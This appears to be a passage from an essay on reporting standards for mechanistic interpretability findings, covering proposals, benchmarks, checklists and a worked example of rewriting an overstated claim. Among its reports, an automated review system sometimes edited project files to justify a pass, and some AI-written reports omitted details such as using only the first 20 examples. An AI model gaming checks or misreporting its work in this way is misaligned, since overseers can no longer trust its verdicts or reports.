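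The strongest argument against requiring more documentation is that people use these tools because they are easy to use, and some of those people go on to test or correct published claims. Lin reported almost 5,000 graphs from users when he announced the feature. Earlier software required a dataset and a chosen measure before it could find a circuit, while circuit-tracer needs only one prompt. If users had to fill in a long form before every export, many would take a screenshot instead. The software should fill in the record itself, since it already has the model's name, the settings and the scores. Users would only need to add information the software lacks, such as how many other prompts they tried before choosing this one.

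Software that interprets the graphs for people will need the same record. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, reports that experts can take hours to reach a useful conclusion from one graph. It presents a system of AI agents that traces the links and answers questions in ordinary language. A user might see a one-sentence answer and no graph. To check it, they would need to know which nodes and links the agents followed, and what the threshold had already removed.

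## Standards for reporting a finding

A record attached to an exported graph can preserve the settings used to produce it, but researchers may still overstate the finding when they describe it. Several groups have therefore proposed standards for how researchers measure findings, word them and let others check them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent challenge and includes cherry-picked examples as part of it. The proposals differ mainly in whether they would check a paper's public discussion, wording, methods or code.

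### Guidelines from public review

Lan and colleagues published a call for auditing standards at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. They propose setting up a public website before writing any rules. Researchers would use it to post work that rarely fits into a paper, such as failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments. Users would cite these results when they debate proposed guidelines, and professional auditors could later adopt the guidelines that hold up. The site would also link each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions behind it, and warn people following the claim if any of these turned out to be wrong.

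Three precedents have been cited for reporting standards in interpretability. MIAME lists the minimum that biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. High Integrity C++ is a set of rules for writing reliable software for cars and aircraft. These standards serve different purposes. A biologist can satisfy MIAME by fully describing a weak experiment, but weak evidence would get a low GRADE rating. Interpretability researchers will probably find it easier to agree on what to disclose than on how far to trust a result.

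Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imagined patching study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The auditors check the prompts and baselines, reproduce the main plots and find no problems. Then they notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the answer "urgent". When they use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have little effect or a negative one.

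This can happen when a patch raises the logits of both answers. Suppose it raises both from 2 to 4, while the only other token stays at 2 (these numbers are invented). The probability of "urgent" rises from 33 to 47 per cent, but "non-urgent" remains equally likely. Replication alone would have confirmed the misleading plots. The logit difference can also mislead, as in the landmark example in the opening section, so the auditor needs to see both logits.

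Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet gathered users for the platform. The platform would depend on researchers doing checks that currently bring them little prestige, so the proposal tries to encourage this work by crediting small contributions on public profiles.

### Minimum numbers and careful wording

*Criterion M1 — Reliability*, a page of the online framework Mechanistic Validity, is much more specific. It requires a confidence interval for every main score, based on at least 100 random subsamples that each contain 80 per cent of the prompts. Researchers should also compare at least three splits of the prompts, report variation between random seeds, and state whether they tested the claim on checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). For a score between 0 and 1, the page describes an interval no wider than 0.05 as a "reasonable threshold".

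The subsampling step can make a result look too certain. If each subsample contains 80% of the prompts, drawn without repeats, the subsamples overlap heavily and their averages vary too little. The variance of those averages is (1 − 0.8) / 0.8, or a quarter, of the variance that the full sample's mean should have. The interval is therefore half as wide as it should be, so one reported as 0.05 wide should be about 0.10 wide. An ordinary bootstrap avoids this problem.

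Even a correct interval describes only the mean. The head in the opening section restored anywhere from 10 to 120 per cent of the logit difference, yet it would meet the threshold with about 840 similarly varied prompts.

*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, another page of the framework, deals with wording. It separates claims about a model's components from claims about the procedure they carry out and the problem they solve. Evidence about components does not by itself support the other claims. The page suggests more cautious wordings, adapted here:

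| Evidence | Wording to avoid | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| Patching some components changes the output | "The model computes X" | "These components are causally involved in the behaviour" |
| One search returns a circuit | "The circuit for X" | "A circuit faithful to X under this procedure" |
| A faithfulness score | "The circuit is 87 per cent faithful" | "87 per cent under this ablation method, on these prompts" |
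| A mechanism found in one model | "Language models do X by…" | "In this model family, a mechanism consistent with…" |

A component's name can also overstate what the component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Pythia-160M that researchers studying the indirect-object task had called a "previous-token head". On 150 texts from a general collection, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases (95 per cent interval about 34 to 50). The label may fit the original prompts better, although an automated agent studying the task didn't find the pattern consistently either. Readers will assume that "previous-token head" describes what the head usually does.

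To limit such claims, the Lens page recommends reporting coverage, the number of tested cases in which a claim holds divided by the number tested. Its example is a head in GPT-2 small whose "main role" McDougall and colleagues described as copy suppression, or lowering the score of words that have already appeared. The page treats their figure of 76.9 per cent as a share of prompts, but they presented it as the share of the head's impact that copy suppression explains. A description could fit nearly every prompt and still leave a quarter of the effect unexplained, so researchers need to specify what a coverage figure counts.

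### Shared benchmarks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardises the test rather than the report. It is a benchmark with four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Each original prompt is paired with a fixed altered version, so researchers can't get different results by choosing different alterations. Researchers submit their circuits or features for scoring on private test data, and the results appear on public leaderboards.

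Mueller and colleagues found that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different aims, so they defined two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a circuit does the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when the circuit behaves more like the model. To calculate them, they plot faithfulness against the share of edges in the circuit, from 0.1 to 100 per cent:

CPR = the area under the curve

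CMD = the area between the curve and 1

Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.6 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.4 over the other half. The CPR is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.0, which looks like a perfect match if 1 is the target. The CMD is 0.4, because every circuit's faithfulness is 0.4 away from the model's value of 1. Circuits small enough for a person to study have little influence on either score, because those with less than a tenth of the edges make up only a tenth of the range.

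On the benchmark, features from sparse autoencoders, a popular method, were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables a model uses in a task. This result helps researchers choose a method, but a good method can still return a wrong circuit in a particular study. Mueller and colleagues designed the two scores to compare methods, not individual circuits.

### Running the code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that reruns a study's code, checks whether the results support the conclusions, and tests whether the findings extend to new data or models. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people.

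More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a project could fail and still have correct findings. One check was for repetitive code, and a project failed a check if any of three automated runs marked it as a failure. AI agents also often fixed their errors later in the same project. The study included only ten human projects, too few to show how often published work fails.

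One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit, but a rerun gave 0.72. The original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Another report claimed strong support for its hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. In a third project, ablating the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating a random one.

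Human reviewers found 87 problems across the projects. The system found 67 of them and 51 others. When Bai and colleagues prevented it from running the code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from more than 80 per cent to around 45 per cent. The comparison is limited because the reviewers were three of the paper's own authors and only one of them reviewed each project. In early runs, the system also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. People still need to check its verdicts, particularly since an AI system that appears to replicate a finding may partly be remembering it. Haklay and colleagues found signs that a language model had memorised at least one published circuit analysis.

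### What conferences ask for

In practice, most authors' reporting requirements come from conferences. NeurIPS (2021), a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a paper checklist that drew on earlier reproducibility checklists and documentation schemes. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for ACL conferences, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one.

The only statistics question on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist was whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. By 2023, it also covered other information about statistical significance. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, accepts that the original question was useful, because some results vary wildly between runs, but calls the later expansion "statistics creep".

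NeurIPS doesn't require authors to report error bars. From the beginning, its checklist has let them answer "no" with a justification, such as the amount of computation required. A copy from April 2026, *paper information checklist*, keeps this rule and adds that a "no" is not generally grounds for rejection. NeurIPS (2022) also let authors withhold code because it was proprietary.

Random seeds are a sensible example for papers that train networks, but a patching experiment on a trained model may not use a seed, and its results vary mainly with the prompts and the analyst's choices. In Mahale's study of the indirect-object task, fixing the seed reduced the rate of disagreement by only about 0.1 percentage points. An interpretability researcher can honestly tick "yes" for error bars around a mean without showing how much results vary between individual prompts.

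| Proposal | What someone checks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Claims, follow-up results and public arguments | Published proposal; platform without users |
| Mechanistic Validity | Stability of scores and wording of claims | Online framework with suggested thresholds |
| Mueller and colleagues | Methods, on shared tasks | Public leaderboards open to submissions |
| Bai and colleagues | Code, data and conclusions | Tested on 30 projects |
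| Conference checklists | Authors' answers about their own papers | In use at NeurIPS and ACL venues |

Lin and Liu's proposal for a section on causal assumptions would add another item for authors to disclose.

### From one model to others

Even results from ten thousand prompts on GPT-2 small are evidence about only one network. Trott treats generalising from one model to others as a sampling problem. Researchers want to draw conclusions about a population of models but seldom define that population. The models that exist are also not a representative sample, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes.

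It is also unclear what it would mean for two models to share a mechanism. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence:

| Correspondence | Example |
|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Position | The heads are in the middle layers of both models |
| Development | The heads emerge after the same amount of training |
| Relations | The heads feed similar heads in the next layer |
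| Configuration | The heads' weights have a similar geometric arrangement |

Trott's comparison of Pythia training runs, described in the opening section, is stronger evidence for consistency in when the heads develop than in where they are in the model. The attention curves over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same model size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier. These high correlations are not very surprising, because any two curves that rise at about the same time will be strongly correlated. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not how they affect the output, and all the models came from one family trained on the same data. The results are a reason to look for such heads in another Pythia model, but weaker grounds for expecting them to behave the same way in a different family.

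Trott accepts that generalisation is not a concern for researchers who only want to understand a particular model. An engineer auditing one deployed system would be in this position. For everyone else, the Lens page offers a reasonable rule, which is to either test the mechanism in another model family or add a few words limiting the claim to the family tested.

### What each claim needs

The table below combines these proposals with the problems described in earlier sections. The requirements become stricter as the claim becomes wider.

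| Claim about | Inputs | Statistics | Controls | Caveat to state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | The prompt, any comparison prompt, and the number of others tried | Exact effect and strength of the intervention; no confidence interval | The same intervention on other components | The effect may not occur on other prompts |
| One template | A random sample of words to fill it, with any exclusions | Median, quartiles, number of failures, and an interval for the median | Other heads, or random circuits of the same size; a second ablation method | Other phrasings are untested |
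| One task | Several templates and natural examples, some kept for the final test | Results for each template; intervals that resample whole templates | Transfer between templates; a suitable null baseline | Which versions of the task are missing |
| One whole model | A broad sample of text, including text where the component should be inactive | Precision, recall, and the share of the effect explained | Competing descriptions; a search for other functions | Rare uses may be missing |
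| Several models | Several training runs and at least two model families | Results for each model, with models as the sample size | A definition of "same mechanism" fixed in advance | The models are not a random sample |

Resampling whole templates matters because prompts that share a template are not independent evidence about other wordings. Suppose a study uses 50 prompts from each of four templates, and a head restores 80 per cent of the logit difference on every prompt from three templates and none on prompts from the fourth. The mean is 60 per cent. Treating all 200 prompts as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about 55 to 65. Treating the four templates as the sample gives an interval from about −4 to 124, so the study provides almost no information about the average over other templates, and adding another thousand prompts from the same four would not narrow this interval.

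### Rewriting an overstated finding

The abstract of a hypothetical paper includes the sentence "Head 9.2 stores the model's knowledge of capital cities." The researchers put randomly chosen countries into "The capital of [country] is" and paired each prompt with one about a different country. They kept the 40 pairs for which the model named both capitals correctly. For each pair, they patched the head's activations from the original prompt into the other and measured how much of the logit difference this restored.

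| Logit difference restored | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 3 |
| 10–39% | 5 |
| 40–59% | 10 |
| 60–79% | 15 |
| 80% or more | 7 |

The median was 62 per cent, with quartiles of 48 and 74. With 40 values, the 14th and 27th smallest give an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the median, here 55 to 67. The other heads in the layer each had a median of 3 per cent or less. The researchers had decided before the experiment to count anything below 10 per cent as a failure. Three of the 40 prompts were failures, a rate of 7.5 per cent, but the true rate for such prompts could plausibly be from about 2 to 20 per cent.

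The failures were Mexico, Panama and Luxembourg, whose capitals contain the country's name. The model might copy the name in these cases without needing the head. Only one other country in the sample, Kuwait, has such a capital, and the head restored 58 per cent there. If failures were unrelated to names, all three would fall among those four countries only about once in 2,500 samples. That figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the failures and could have noticed many others. They should report the pattern as a hypothesis, test it on new countries and keep the three prompts in the results.

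The original sentence goes beyond these data in several ways. Patching can show that the head's activation affects the answer, but the head may only carry information that another part stores. One sentence template can't represent all of the model's knowledge of capitals, and the experiment excluded every country that the model got wrong. A sentence that the data support would be:

"On 40 prompts of the form 'The capital of [country] is', restoring head 9.2 recovered a median of 62 per cent of the logit difference (quartiles 48 and 74), but less than 10 per cent on three of the prompts."

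The methods section should add that the researchers drew the countries at random and kept only correct answers. The abstract should name the model and state that the researchers did not test other phrasings. If space is short, "Head 9.2 contributes to naming capitals on one template, with exceptions" is still accurate and about as short as the original.

### Objections to stricter standards

A checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is. The imagined heart-attack study would pass most items and still reach the wrong conclusion, and Bai and colleagues warn that passing their checks doesn't guarantee quality. They also found yes-or-no questions unreliable when the evidence was mixed. In their informal experience, the system could find more problems without a checklist because it was free to look elsewhere. Lan and colleagues respond that guidelines should be only one part of a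 review and should never be taken as proof that a paper is correct. Requiring the results themselves also helps, because readers learn more from the quartiles and the three failures than from a tick beside "variation reported".

Strict rules could also discourage exploration. The discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme began with graphs of individual poems, and a rule requiring hundreds of prompts might have delayed it. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from starting informally, and want only minimal requirements. Under the standards in the table above, a researcher can publish a result from one prompt without a confidence interval, as long as the claim is about that prompt. This will work only if reviewers accept narrow claims. NeurIPS has made some room for them in 2026 with separate contribution types for "Concept & Feasibility" and "Negative Results".

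The objection that numerical thresholds are arbitrary is largely correct. The rewritten sentence in the capital-city example is accurate, but its interval is 12 percentage points wide and would exceed the framework's suggested limit of 5. A study with thousands of prompts could meet that limit and still make the original claim about storing knowledge. The 0.8 guideline for circuit overlap also treats small and large circuits differently. But a cutoff can be useful if researchers choose it before they see the data. The count of three failures would mean much less if the researchers had picked the 10 per cent cutoff afterwards.

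The computation required can be substantial, but some of the recommended statistics need almost none. Once researchers have saved a score for each prompt, they can calculate quartiles and bootstrap intervals without running the model again. Some circuit searches can also be repeated from saved scores. For GPT-2 small, the scores of all 32,491 edges on 100 prompts come to about 3.2 million numbers, or 13 megabytes. If the method averages those scores and keeps the largest, a laptop can resample the prompts and select a new circuit a hundred times. Testing the hundred circuits would still require running the model, and methods that remove edges one at a time would have to repeat the whole search.

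Checking other people's work also takes time. Bai and colleagues' reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per project, and often spent more than 3.35 hours on those written by people. Their automated system took about an hour for the human-written projects. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive testing may be too expensive for the largest models, and outsiders often can't run those models. Researchers in that position can still report the prompts they tried, the failures and the checks that were too expensive to run.

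### Labelling preliminary work

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes some early results in monthly notes. In the August *Circuits Updates* (2025), the team asks readers to treat these results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The team can then share small findings that it might never write up, without implying that they have passed the checks expected of a paper.

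One of the notes states at the start that it examines a single attribution graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to give the square root of 27 when it was told to act as a preschool student, but answered correctly without that instruction. In the graph, features for speaking as a child appeared to increase the activity of features for "I don't know". The researchers then strengthened one of the child features on a different prompt, "How old are you?", and the model replied that it was five. They call the circuit "proposed" and list questions for further work.

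The label is less useful when someone quotes a result without it. The same note says that "we can see the model make the leap" from a preschool student to a child of preschool age. That would sound like an established finding in a news article or social media post. A safer version would state the limit in the sentence: "In one attribution graph, features for 'preschool student' appear to activate features for young children."
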